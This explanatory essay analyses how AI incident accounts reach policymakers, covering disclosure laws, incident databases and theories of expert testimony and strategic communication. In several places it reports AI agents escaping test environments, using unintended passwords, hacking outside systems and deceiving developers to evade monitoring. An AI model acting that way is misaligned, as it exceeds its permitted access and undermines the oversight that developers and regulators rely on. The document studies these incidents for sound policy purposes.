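# How policymakers form beliefs about AI incidents from secondhand expert accounts

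## How an AI incident becomes known outside the company

An AI incident is an event in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system causes harm or breaches a limit people have set for it. Examples include a chatbot telling a patient to take a dangerous dose of a drug, and a coding agent leaving its test environment and opening a server it had no permission to access, even if this causes no harm. Policymakers (legislators, their senior aides, ministers and the officials who shape public rules) have to decide how the law should treat such events, but they almost never see the evidence themselves and rely on accounts that are often already secondhand.

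An intermediary is any person or group that passes on an account of an incident they did not witness, or that selects what others may see of it. A company's press office is therefore an intermediary even if its staff have read every log, because they decide what the company discloses.

### From the logs to the legislator

The evidence begins as system logs, which record a model's commands, outputs and network connections. Engineers choose what to record and what to watch, usually long before anything goes wrong. In the TIME article *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, Booth (2026) cites an anonymous OpenAI employee who said the company carefully monitors what agents do on its coding platform but runs models under evaluation on a separate system that it does not monitor by default.

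Company investigators read some or all of the logs. Agents can take thousands of actions over a weekend, so someone has to choose which runs to open and when to stop looking. The investigators' internal report is likely to be the fullest account of the incident, and most outsiders never see it.

The developer's executives, lawyers and press staff decide whether to publish anything and which details to withhold, sometimes with good reason, because describing the flaw would help the next attacker. Their statement is usually the first account, the earliest public statement by a party with direct evidence of the incident. But a victim can publish first. In July 2026, Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, announced a break-in five days before OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible. An evaluator, an outside organisation that tests models or investigates their behaviour, can also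 write its own account, but it generally has only the access the developer grants.

Journalists choose the incident, the angle and the people to quote, and most of the people they quote have not seen the logs either. Advocates pick incidents that help or hurt a bill they care about. Employees who talk without the company's permission may supply what the company's statement left out, though each of them saw only a part. Finally, an aide condenses these accounts into a page or a list of questions. The aide may well cut more than anyone before them, though policymakers probably seldom think of their own aide as an intermediary.

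The order in which people learn of an incident varies. A company can brief a minister directly, which removes several retellings but leaves the minister with a single source that has an interest in the outcome.

### Distortion and revision

A retelling distorts an incident when it differs from what the evidence supported at the time. An invented case shows the forms this takes. A developer runs a coding agent 200 times on a hard repair task and tells it to finish no matter what. In three runs, the agent uses a password that nobody meant it to have and opens a neighbouring test server, which holds no customer data. The investigators think there is about a 70% chance that the agent came across the password in an old log file. The other possibility is that an engineer's script gave it the password by mistake.

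The company's statement reports the three runs out of 200 but omits a caveat, the instruction to finish at any cost. A caveat is a condition or limit that belongs to a finding, such as the test setting that produced it. A spokesperson then minimises the incident by calling it "a brief configuration issue", which doesn't convey that an agent used somebody else's password. A newspaper exaggerates the incident by reporting that an AI "hacked company servers", when only one test server was involved, and by leaving out the 197 uneventful runs.

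An advocate writes to a legislator that the agent took the password from a log file, stating as fact what the investigators considered 70% likely. The legislator's aide, working from the letter and the newspaper, writes that "independent evaluators" discovered this, although only the company's own staff investigated. This changed attribution especially misleads careful readers, who give more weight to findings from outsiders. Blame can shift in the same way, for instance if someone writes in another memo that the engineer leaked the password.

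Suppose that two weeks later the investigators recover logs from another machine and find eleven such runs instead of three, and the company publishes the new figure. The account has changed a great deal, but this is revision rather than distortion because the change follows from new evidence. To tell revision from distortion, a reader has to compare each account with the evidence its author could have had on that date, not with what was learned later. Even if the log-file theory later proves correct, the advocate's letter was a distortion when it was sent, because it claimed a certainty that no one had then.

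The test is hard to apply from outside the company. If the company already had the other machine's logs when it published the figure of three, the later figure of eleven corrects an omission but looks like a revision. Readers can tell the two apart only if the first statement gives the date and extent of the evidence behind it.

### Why disclosure is mostly voluntary

No law in California, New York or the European Union requires a developer to tell the public about every AI incident. Developers must report only a narrow class of events, and they report them to an agency. The developer makes the initial judgment about whether an event belongs to that class. The invented password case would almost certainly not require a report under any of these laws. When an incident falls below the reporting thresholds, the company decides whether the public learns of it, unless a victim, an evaluator or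 an employee speaks.

#### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, applies to "frontier" models, those whose training took more than 10^26 computing operations. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), an archive copy of the statute, has four kinds of "critical safety incident" that a developer must report:

- unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), or their alteration or theft, where death or bodily injury results;
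- harm from a catastrophic risk that has come to pass;
- loss of control of a model, where this causes death or bodily injury;
- a model's use of deception against its own developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to bring out that behaviour, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

New York's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* lists the same four kinds of incident in nearly the same words. It takes effect on 1 January 2027.

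Both laws require companies to report some incidents that fall below the thresholds Booth describes. According to Booth, a company has to disclose an incident only if it threatens to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to do over $1 billion of damage to property. Those figures come from the definition of "catastrophic risk", which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to harm on that scale in a single incident by giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. The figures therefore apply to the item on catastrophic harm and, through its last condition, to the item on deception, but not to the other two items. If a developer loses control of a model and one person suffers a bodily injury, the developer has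 to report it. Deception of the developer can be reportable even if no one is injured. For the item on catastrophic harm, the laws cover fewer incidents than Booth's wording suggests, because the harm must actually have occurred.

Booth's practical point still largely holds after the correction. A break-in that injures nobody and costs less than $1 billion falls outside both laws unless the deception item covers it, and the July 2026 breach was probably such a case. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, an AI law think tank, told Booth that the bar was so high that "only the most grievous incidents" would reach the authorities. That seems right for incidents without injury.

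Lawyers' summaries can also contain errors. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025), a law firm's client note, applies the reporting duty to "large frontier developers", those with annual revenue above $500 million, but the statute applies it to every frontier developer. According to the note, the report must also state whether the incident involved the use of a frontier model, whereas the statute specifies "internal use". The missing word would matter to a legislator worried about what companies do with unreleased models.

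New York's reporting threshold used to be lower. According to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, from the law firm Wiley, the legislature passed the bill in June 2025, the governor signed it that December after negotiating changes, and the amended text became law on 27 March 2026. Under the earlier text, as Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act* summarises it, a reportable "safety incident" included an event suggesting that a model could cause critical harm, such as a model acting on its own in ways no user had requested. Alex Bores, the bill's sponsor in the state legislature, wrote after the July breach that the earlier version would have required its disclosure, and he blamed lobbying for the change. Mondaq's summary makes his claim about disclosure plausible but doesn't show who caused the change.

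Even mandatory reports give lawmakers limited detail. In California, a developer fills in a form with the date, the reasons the event qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened and whether internal use was involved. The developer does not have to submit logs. California and New York both exempt these reports from their public-records laws. California's attorney general or Office of Emergency Services may, but need not, forward a report to the legislature, and must first weigh trade secrets and security. The legislatures are guaranteed only an annual report of anonymised, aggregated information, starting in 2027 in California and 2028 in New York. A California legislator may therefore learn of an incident from an agency's summary of the developer's short statement, without the developer's name.

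Both statutes also forbid materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, except for reasonable statements made in good faith. This might deter a developer from grossly understating such a risk, but it would not apply to a missing caveat about an incident that poses no catastrophic risk.

#### The European Union

The EU's AI Act sets its threshold for a serious incident by type of harm, with no minimum number of people harmed. The European Commission's online text of *Article 3* defines an incident as "serious" if an AI system directly or indirectly causes death or serious harm to health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, an infringement of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. The legal analysis *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (2024) points out that the list is not ordered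 by severity.

Article 73 requires providers of "high-risk" systems, such as those for hiring, education or border control, to report incidents. The European Commission's *Article 73* reproduces the text as amended to July 2026. This duty was originally due to start on 2 August 2026. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, has since postponed the main high-risk obligations to December 2027 and August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. Article 73 is in a different chapter from the postponed sections, but one of those sections contains the rules that classify a system as high-risk, so it is unclear how much anyone has to report under Article 73 yet.

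Article 55 of the EU AI Act, as quoted on the website of the law firm Mishcon de Reya, requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". The article doesn't specify a number of days, but the *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which companies may sign and use to demonstrate compliance, does.

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Recipient |
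|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Frontier developers | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Office of Emergency Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority such as the police |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Frontier developers | 72 hours after determining, or having reason to believe, that an incident occurred; 24 hours for imminent risk, as in California | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; for the 24-hour notice, an appropriate authority |
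| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for critical infrastructure or a widespread infringement | National market surveillance authorities |
| EU AI Act, Article 55, with the Code | Providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk | 2 days for critical infrastructure; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach; 10 for a death; 15 for other serious harm | AI Office and, where applicable, national authorities |

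The Code has better rules for revising reports than the American statutes do. A developer in California or New York that learns more after filing "may" amend its report. A signatory of the Code must note in its report which required facts it does not yet have, update an unresolved case at least every four weeks, and file a final report with a root cause analysis within 60 days of resolving it. An official who reads these reports in order can see what the company knew and when. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, the Commission has also published a reporting template and made clear that filing a report is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should make it less risky for a company to file an early, incomplete report. The public sees little of this because the Code's public transparency measure covers summaries of safety frameworks and model reports, but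 not incident reports.

The scope of the European duty is in dispute. The Code sets a five-day deadline for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches, but the Act prevails over the Code, and its definition of a serious incident does not mention cybersecurity. A hack therefore qualifies only if it has consequences that the definition covers, such as serious harm to property. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market, and this exclusion may cover a model being tested internally. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the July breach was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

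The AI Office sent information requests to OpenAI and Anthropic after judging the documents they had volunteered insufficient, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) as retold in Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026). News coverage can obscure doubt about whether a company had to report an incident. Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*, from September 2026, opens by saying that OpenAI had not reported an incident known as "RubyGems" as EU rules require. Further down, the article says the law is not entirely clear on how severe an incident must be for the duty to apply. The Commission's spokesperson, as paraphrased, told Euractiv that the AI Office knew of the incident, was in contact with OpenAI and had received no formal report. A reader who sees only the headline may conclude that OpenAI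 broke the rules, although no violation had been established.

### Public incident databases

Because official reports are confidential, people who want to know how often AI goes wrong tend to turn to public databases, which draw largely on news coverage. One is the AI Incident Database, run by the nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative. Anyone can submit to it, and most submissions are links to news stories. Editors review them and file stories about the same event under one incident number.

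The AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor of the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly rich countries, relies much more on automation. It gathers news articles and sorts them into categories, chiefly "incidents", which have led to harm, and "hazards", which might. Each entry has a summary and a rationale for the classification, both tagged "AI generated", and a notice that the content does not represent the OECD's official views. An aide who writes that "the OECD recorded an incident" omits this notice and attributes to the OECD a language model's summary of a journalist's secondhand account.

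The OECD entry *AI-Generated Legislative Drafts Overwhelm US Congressional Lawyers* shows how wide the category can get. It describes congressional staff and outside groups using chatbots to draft bills, with so many errors that Congress's lawyers spend longer correcting the drafts than they would writing from scratch. The monitor classifies this as an AI Incident. In its rationale, it counts the disruption of legislative work, a "risk of lawsuits" and "potential unintended legal consequences" for millions of people as harm that has already happened, but only the disruption has. The entry also describes a practice spread across many offices rather than a single event with a date. The extra work is a real burden, and a broad definition may reasonably include it, but neither state law would come close to covering such a case.

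By contrast, the OECD's monitor files *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny* as a hazard because, according to the entry's rationale, the source article describes "no realized harm or incident". Yet according to the summary a few lines above, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic hacked outside companies and caused cybersecurity breaches. The model that wrote the rationale may have worked from one article about future dangers while the summary drew on more. Anyone who counted incidents from these two entries would include the badly drafted bills and leave out the break-ins.

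Counts from such a source can show how much press attention AI failures get and which subjects draw it, and the entries are a quick way to find the underlying articles. The counts cannot give an incident rate, because nobody has compared them with the number of systems in use. A rising count might mean more incidents, more reporters on the subject or a looser classifier, and the count alone cannot distinguish between these. An entry can also cover more than one event, as the one on escaped agents covers incidents from two companies. Events that a company kept to itself are missing. Ten articles under an entry may all rest on one company statement, in which case they are shared-source reports and amount to one piece of evidence.

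Incident databases are now part of official procedure. In *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template*, the European Commission says it seeks to align its approach to Article 73 with international initiatives, including the OECD's monitor. Signatories of the Code of Practice commit to searching sources such as media reports and incident databases for serious incidents involving their own models. If a company's statement first made an incident public, that search can turn up a machine summary of a newspaper report based on the same statement.

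## Theory of learning from experts who have interests of their own

A legislator who reads that an AI agent broke out of its test environment cannot open the logs and probably could not interpret them. Philosophers disagree about whether a belief that rests on someone else's evidence can be rational. *Epistemic Dependence* (Hardwig, 1985) argues that it can. On this view, a legislator who has good reasons to think that an engineer has good reasons for a claim also has good reasons to believe it. Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example is a particle physics paper with 99 authors, many of whom would not know how the team arrived at a given number in it. Similarly, an executive who signs a company's statement about an incident probably relies on the engineers who read the logs.

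Hardwig's justification for deferring to experts has limits. A chain of trust has to end with a person who has the evidence, so an aide gains nothing by trusting a columnist who trusts an advocate who never spoke to anyone who saw the logs. Laypeople may also refuse to defer to an expert who has a stake in the outcome, is lying, won't admit a mistake or is covering for colleagues. Hardwig thought such suspicions matter more to laypeople than to fellow experts, who can test the argument itself. Almost everyone who describes an AI incident to a legislator has a stake in what the legislator does next, so legislators may have grounds to refuse more often than not. When experts disagree, Hardwig advises laypeople to suspend belief or, failing that, to accept that their choice has no rational basis. A committee considering a bill can't really suspend belief, since leaving the law alone is also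 a decision.

### Choosing between two witnesses

Goldman (2001) argues in *Experts* that a layperson who cannot judge two experts' reasons may still have grounds for thinking that one expert's reasons are better than the other's. He discusses five kinds of evidence for this: the arguments the experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by people qualified to judge expertise (including formal credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

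Suppose a senator with no technical training attends a committee hearing on the invented incident in which a coding agent used a password that nobody meant it to have. The developer's head of security testifies that the agent did this only because staff had told it to finish no matter what, and that customers will never see it happen. An outside researcher testifies that the behaviour is general and will occur in customers' systems.

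The witnesses' arguments help the senator less than one might expect. Goldman distinguishes esoteric statements, whose truth only a specialist can judge, from exoteric ones, which a layperson can check. The claim that staff told the agent to finish at any cost is exoteric once the committee has a copy of the instruction, but the claim that the behaviour won't recur elsewhere is esoteric. The senator may still notice that one witness rebuts every point while the other leaves several unanswered, and Goldman accepts this as a fallible sign of greater expertise. He trusts quick, smooth answers much less, because coaching produces them too. In an AI hearing, the researcher may also be unable to answer the company's points because the company never shared the logs. It would therefore help to ask what each witness has had access to before drawing any conclusion from who won the exchange.

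Suppose that 200 scientists have signed a letter supporting the researcher. The number alone is weak evidence that the researcher is right. Goldman compares experts who adopt a leader's opinion to a guru's followers, whose agreement gives an outsider no further reason to believe the guru. A signatory who has seen the same behaviour in another laboratory's agents should count for much more than one who was convinced by the researcher's blog post.

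Credentials have a similar weakness, since authorities tend to certify people who accept the same methods and facts as they do. A credential can also have little bearing on the question being asked. A prize for designing neural networks is good evidence that a witness understands how models learn, but only weak evidence that the witness knows what an agent did in a particular incident.

An expert's interests are often the easiest thing to find out about them. The head of security probably owns shares in the company, and the researcher's institute may depend on donors who worry about AI. Goldman cites a 1999 comparison of economic analyses of new cancer drugs, in which 38% of the analyses with nonprofit funding reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5% of those with drug company funding. Slanted analysis may not explain the whole gap, because companies may prefer to fund studies of drugs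 they expect to do well. Knowing experts' interests is most useful when only one of them has a stake, and here both do. They may even share a bias, since people who build powerful AI and people who warn about it both gain influence if senators believe that AI is powerful. Senators could not detect that bias from the two witnesses' disagreement.

Goldman suggests that experts' track records may be the best evidence. A claim that only experts can assess now may be one that laypeople can check later. For example, only an astronomer can predict an eclipse a century ahead, but anyone can see whether it happens. The senator's staff could look up whether the researcher predicted this kind of incident, and whether the company had to correct its accounts of earlier ones. Senators have weeks for such research, which jurors can't do during a trial. The method fails when witnesses' past predictions had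 no dates or thresholds, and someone who is good at forecasting what models will be able to do may not be good at explaining why one agent misbehaved.

A 2024 reply to Goldman, *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, argues for giving up on solving the problem, partly out of doubt that laypeople can reliably reach a better justified judgment from conflicting testimony. That standard may be too demanding for the senator, who has to vote anyway and would benefit from an estimate only somewhat better than a guess.

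### Bayes' rule and reports that share a source

Bayes' rule gives the amount by which a probability should move when new evidence arrives. It is simplest in terms of odds, the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false. Suppose the senator starts with a 10% probability that the developer's agents misuse passwords in customers' systems, which is odds of 1 to 9. An evaluator then reports that they do. The senator thinks there was an 80% chance of such a report if the claim is true and a 20% chance if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 4. The odds rise to 4 to 9, a probability of about 31%.

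Suppose instead that the senator never sees the report but reads three news stories that copy it. If the senator wrongly treats the stories as independent, the likelihood ratio becomes 4 × 4 × 4 = 64, the odds become 64 to 9, and the probability rises to about 88%. The correct figure is still 31%, because the reporters would have written the same stories if the evaluator had been mistaken. If the senator then reads the report and counts it as a fourth independent piece of evidence, the probability rises to about 97%.

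Goldman derives a general condition from the same rule. Once one source has made a claim, a second source that agrees adds evidence only to the extent that this ratio exceeds 1:

P(second agrees | first reports it, claim true) ÷ P(second agrees | first reports it, claim false)

For a pure copyist, both probabilities are 1, so the ratio is 1. A newspaper that repeats 40% of the evaluator's reports, regardless of which are right, also has a ratio of 1, so its story adds no evidence. But suppose a reporter phones affected customers before publishing, and would publish 90% of the time if the claim were true and 60% of the time if it were false. The story has a ratio of 1.5 and raises the senator's probability from 31% to 40%. This is much less than a second investigation would add.

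Goldman also thinks people should not assume by default that experts are independent, because people who work in the same field so often take their views from the same third party. The case against that assumption is even stronger for AI incidents. Few parties have direct evidence of an incident, so twenty outside accounts may well come from one or two originals.

The likelihood ratio can also account for a speaker's interests. For example, a company might describe minor incidents as minor 95% of the time and serious incidents as minor 80% of the time. A senator who starts at 50% should lower the probability of a serious incident only to 46% when the company says "minor", but raise it to 80% when the company says "serious". The senator therefore learns much more from an admission than from a reassurance. The calculation's weakness is that somebody has to supply the 95% and the 80%. Companies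 choose their words based on how they expect senators to read them, and senators take this into account, so a theory has to work out both sides' behaviour together.

### What an interested adviser can convey

Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, built the standard theory of learning from experts who have interests of their own, usually called the Crawford–Sobel model. A sender who knows something that a receiver does not sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects both of them. The message is called "cheap talk" because it costs nothing to send and the receiver cannot check it. They proved that the sender will reveal only which of several ranges the truth lies in. Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, corrected errors in the proof, and the theorem stands.

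In the simplest version, an incident's severity is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The legislator wants a rule exactly as strict as the incident is severe, and its loss is the square of the difference between strictness and severity. An advocate knows the true severity and wants a rule stricter than the legislator does by a fixed amount, called the bias, which is 1/20 here.

The advocate cannot convey exact numbers. If the legislator believed them, an advocate who knew that the severity was 0.50 would say 0.55. The legislator would learn to subtract 0.05, and the advocate would then say 0.60. Broad categories are more stable because an advocate who called a middling incident "high" would get a much stricter rule than even the advocate wants. The advocate is tempted to exaggerate only when an incident is close to the boundary between two categories. To remove that temptation,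 each boundary has to be at the severity where the advocate would be equally satisfied with either category.

A legislator who hears a category sets the rule at its midpoint. At a boundary, the advocate must be indifferent between the two neighbouring categories, so the advocate's preferred rule (the boundary plus 1/20) must lie halfway between their midpoints. Jain and Roy (2026) show in *Designing Public Information for Strategic Advice* that each category must then be wider than the one below it by four times the bias, which is 0.2 here. With three categories, the widths are w, w + 0.2 and w + 0.4, which add up to 1, so w is about 0.13. Four categories cannot fit, because the extra widths alone would add up to 1.2. The advocate can therefore send at most three distinguishable messages.

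| The advocate's message | Severity it covers | Rule the legislator sets |
|---|---|---|
| "Low" | 0 to 0.13 | 0.07 |
| "Medium" | 0.13 to 0.47 | 0.30 |
| "High" | 0.47 to 1 | 0.73 |

Readers can check the upper boundary by hand. An advocate who knows the severity is 0.467 wants a rule of 0.517, which is exactly halfway between 0.30 and 0.733.

As the bias grows, the number of possible categories falls. Three are possible only if the bias is below 1/12, and two only if it is below 1/4. Once the bias reaches 1/4, the advocate can convey nothing, though both sides still agree that worse incidents call for stricter rules. A small bias does little damage. With a bias of 1/20, the legislator's average squared error is about 0.016, compared with 0.083 without any advice.

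For a company that wants a rule 1/20 more lenient than the legislator does, the same problem is reversed, and the boundaries are at 0.53 and 0.87. "Minor" then covers more than half of all possible incidents, and "severe" covers only the worst 13%. As in the Bayesian example, the company is most informative when it speaks against its own interest, here by calling an incident severe.

In the model, the legislator loses detail but is right on average, because the legislator knows the expert's bias and corrects for it. That assumption is probably too optimistic for a busy legislator reading a press release. Economists have tested the theory in many laboratory experiments, which Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) survey. For example, *Overcommunication in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2006) found that senders revealed more of the truth, and receivers relied on their messages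 more, than the theory predicts. Such trust helps receivers when senders are honest but lets dishonest senders mislead them, so outside the model legislators could well make errors in a consistent direction.

The model's other assumptions are also strong. It assumes that the sender knows the truth exactly, while the investigators of a real incident may be only 70% sure of its cause. It has one sender, who sends one message about one question with answers on a single scale. The sender is not penalised for lying, although California's and New York's laws penalise some false statements about catastrophic risk. In *Lecture 4*, the notes for a graduate course at MIT, Wolitzky (2024) adds that the receiver cannot commit in advance to a way of responding. Wolitzky also points out that there is always an equilibrium in which the receiver ignores every message and the sender has no reason to say anything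 useful. Jain and Roy assume that people settle on the most informative equilibrium because both sides prefer it, but a legislator who distrusts the whole industry may not.

#### Several advisers

A second adviser can help a great deal in theory. If two experts both know how severe the incident was, the legislator could threaten to impose a rule both would hate if their reports disagree. Each would then tell the truth, expecting the other to do the same. Wolitzky calls this "shooting the senders" and doubts that it is robust. Experts sometimes disagree because one has made an honest mistake. If the legislator allows for this, the threat no longer works when the experts report on a single scale, such as severity, and both have large biases.

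Experts can credibly convey more if the question has several dimensions. A developer may want lenient rules but not care whether they cover file access or network access, and a legislator could believe the developer on that point. In a model with at least two dimensions and no bounds on the possible answers, two experts with different biases can together reveal the full answer, each reporting only on matters where they have no stake. This result fails for many bounded ranges of answers. Wolitzky considers partial revelation more realistic and notes that economists have done little work on it.

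Advisers who each know only part of the story raise a different problem. Feddersen and Gradwohl's *Decentralized Advice* compares one sender who has all the information with several senders who each have a distinct but related piece. In the model, the several senders convey nothing to a single receiver but can sometimes reveal everything to several receivers. This result is too stark to apply directly to employees who each saw a few logs, but it is a reason to doubt that a legislator who privately interviews more insiders will necessarily learn more.

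*Hierarchical cheap talk* (Ambrus, Azevedo and Kamada, 2013) studies advice that reaches the decision-maker only through a chain of intermediaries, all of whom want to influence the decision. When nobody randomises their messages, adding intermediaries cannot improve the information that reaches the decision-maker, and their order makes no difference. A biased aide at the end of the chain would then do as much damage as an equally biased press officer at the start. Neither conclusion holds once people randomise. The model includes only strategic distortion, whereas in laboratory experiments people who retell a warning can change it without any motive to do so.

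#### Longer conversations and repeated dealings

Longer conversations can also help, but perhaps not by much. Wolitzky gives an example with a bias of 1/10, where a single message can reveal only whether the severity is above or below 0.3. The two sides do better if the sender first says whether the severity is above 0.2, and a random draw then decides whether the sender may add more detail. Uncertainty about the draw makes senders with mild news more willing to admit it at the start. In this example, the receiver's average squared error falls only from 0.0308 to 0.0300.

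Repeated dealings give advisers a reputation to protect. A company that expects to testify every year has a reason not to mislead senators this year, provided that they eventually learn the truth. They may never learn it if the company's logs stay private. Even if they would, an adviser may not stay honest. *A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) shows that advisers with opposed interests may tell the truth for a while to be believed later, when a lie would benefit them more. Reputation can also make honest experts less candid, since those who want to look competent may shade a surprising finding towards what the audience already expects.

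Public information from a third party can change what an adviser is able to convey, even if that information is unrelated to what the adviser knows. In Jain and Roy's main example, a manufacturer commissions a study of future demand and then asks a regional manager about local conditions. The manager wants to expand more than headquarters does, especially when demand looks strong. If the study reveals demand fully, the manager can convey five levels of local readiness after a weak forecast but nothing after a strong one. Something similar might happen if a public forecast of dangerous AI made legislators, but not developers, want much stricter rules. Developers' accounts of their own incidents would then become less credible when legislators most needed them.

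### Why a firm with evidence should disclose it

A developer can often show its logs as well as give its account of an incident. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* credits Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) with starting the study of this case, in which people can withhold evidence but not falsify it. Theory predicts that firms in this position will disclose everything, even if no law requires it.

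Suppose legislators know that a company has complete logs of an incident whose severity could be anything from 0 to 1. If the company stays silent, they might assume the average, 0.5. But then any company with a milder incident would publish its logs to correct that impression, and only companies with incidents above 0.5 would stay silent. The average severity of those incidents is 0.75, so companies with incidents between 0.5 and 0.75 would now want to publish too. The argument repeats until everyone has published except a company with the worst possible incident, which has nothing to gain either way. Economists call this unravelling.

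Dye (1985), in *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information*, showed that unravelling stops early when outsiders cannot tell whether a firm has any evidence. A company without logs has to stay silent, and a company with damaging logs can stay silent and pass for one without. Let q be the probability that the company has usable logs. With severity spread evenly from 0 to 1, the company publishes if the severity is below a cut-off t and hides the logs if it is above, where

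t = (1 − √(1 − q)) ÷ q

At the cut-off, t, the true severity equals the severity that legislators infer from silence. If the probability that the company has evidence, q, is 75%, then t is two thirds. The company is then silent half of the time, and half of those silences conceal bad evidence. Legislators who hear nothing will estimate a severity of two thirds, which overestimates the average severity for companies that have no logs and underestimates it for companies that are hiding some. Even if q is 96%, companies can hide the worst sixth of incidents.

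What companies record therefore affects what they disclose. If OpenAI leaves its evaluation system unmonitored by default, as Booth's source said, it could believably claim to have no evidence from that system. A law requiring developers to keep logs of such systems, with inspections to confirm that they do, would raise q and might lead developers to disclose more bad news even without a duty to publish it.

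Unravelling also needs an audience that notices silence and distrusts it. People outside the company who haven't heard of an incident can't draw conclusions from the company's failure to discuss it. Even people who notice the silence may be too trusting. *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?* (Jin, Luca and Martin, 2021) reports laboratory experiments in which receivers were not suspicious enough of senders who withheld information, and senders took advantage of this.

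Disclosing an incident can also lead to lawsuits, take staff time and risk helping attackers. *Strategic Communication with Reporting Costs* models interested parties who weigh the cost of reporting against its effect on the decision. They typically never reveal everything, and the decision-maker can sometimes do better by barring one of them from reporting. Kartik, Lee and Suen (2019), in *A Theorem on Bayesian Updating and Applications to Communication Games*, show that when disclosure is costly, adding more interested parties can leave the decision-maker worse off, because each has less reason to disclose if others might. For instance, an evaluator might not write up an incident that it expects the developer to publish. If concealment is costly instead, the effect can reverse, and each party's openness encourages the others to disclose. This is a reason to penalise concealment when several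 parties know about the same incident.

### Lobbying as help to allies

All of these models treat communication as an attempt to change the legislator's mind. Hall and Deardorff (2006), in *Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy*, began from the observation that lobbyists spend much of their time with legislators who already agree with them, which makes little sense if they aim to persuade or buy votes. In their model, a legislator cares about several issues but has too little time and staff to work on them all. A lobbyist offers research, draft text and political intelligence on one issue, which reduces the time and staff needed to work on it. The legislator then does more about that issue without changing their opinions. A legislator who opposed the lobbyist's position would have no use for this help.

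In the password case, an advocacy group might send a well-researched summary of the incident to a senator who already supports licensing AI developers, while an industry association prepares questions about the cost of licences for a senator who opposes it. The material from both groups could be accurate and still distort what the committee learns, because it affects which facts staff spend any time on. The committee would hear most about whatever the better-funded groups had researched, and an aide who pastes a summary into a memo copies its omissions too.

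Contact between lobbyists and allies is weak evidence for the subsidy model, because cheap talk models also predict it. In those models, a legislator learns more from an adviser whose interests are close to the legislator's own. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers have to look at what the contact changes. If it is mainly a subsidy, the legislator will ask more questions, give more speeches and propose more amendments, but their beliefs about the incident will stay the same. The subsidy model is less able to explain why groups court undecided members before a close vote, where persuasion or pressure seems a more natural explanation.

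### The social amplification of risk

In *The Social Amplification of Risk* (1988), Kasperson, Renn, Slovic and colleagues asked why some hazards that experts consider minor cause great alarm while others that experts consider serious attract little notice. They compared society to a chain of signal amplifiers, in which news of an event passes through "stations" such as scientists, reporters, agencies, activists and groups of friends. People at each station select parts of the news, interpret them and strengthen or weaken the signal. The public's response then leads to further effects, including new regulation, lawsuits and distrust of similar technologies, which can greatly exceed the original damage. They named four features of the information that can strengthen the response: its volume, how much people dispute it, how dramatic it is and what it symbolises.

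The framework suits AI incidents in some respects. It covers events that injure nobody but still lead to Senate hearings. Unlike the economic models, it also allows for distortion by people who want nothing from the legislator, such as a reporter who finds escaped agents more interesting than misplaced passwords.

Critics usually object that the framework classifies events better than it predicts them. An analyst can call an outcry amplification and indifference attenuation, so without a way to tell beforehand which will happen, no outcome counts against the framework. Calling a response "amplification" also assumes a correct original level to compare it with, and experts often disagree about how serious an AI incident was. The article is subtitled only "a conceptual framework", though, and it works reasonably well as a list of places to look for distortion. Researchers can derive a testable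 claim from it if they measure the four features before the political response begins. Volume is the hardest to handle because officials' reactions generate news coverage of their own.

### Predictions

| Theory | What it predicts about AI incidents | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Goldman's condition for independent agreement | Readers who follow Bayes' rule do not change their estimate when they see copies of a report they already know | Estimates rise with the number of copies, even when readers can see the common source |
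| Sobel and Crawford's cheap talk | Company statements get vaguer as the company and the legislator want more different rules, and admissions are more specific than reassurances | Legislators consistently underestimate severity after reading company statements, or detail does not depend on the conflict of interest |
| Grossman's and Milgrom's disclosure | Firms publish nearly all their evidence when outsiders know they have it | Firms stay silent about evidence that everyone knows they have, at little cost to their reputation |
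| Dye's disclosure | Firms hide their worst evidence when outsiders cannot tell whether it exists, and publish more once a victim or a logging rule reveals that it does | Proof that evidence exists makes no difference to disclosure |
| Hall and Deardorff's subsidy | Groups take incidents mainly to allies, who then work harder on the issue but keep their opinions | Contact changes allies' beliefs, or groups concentrate on opponents |
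| Kasperson and colleagues' amplification | Of two equally harmful incidents, the more dramatic and more disputed one gets the larger political response | The response follows the harm and does not depend on these features |

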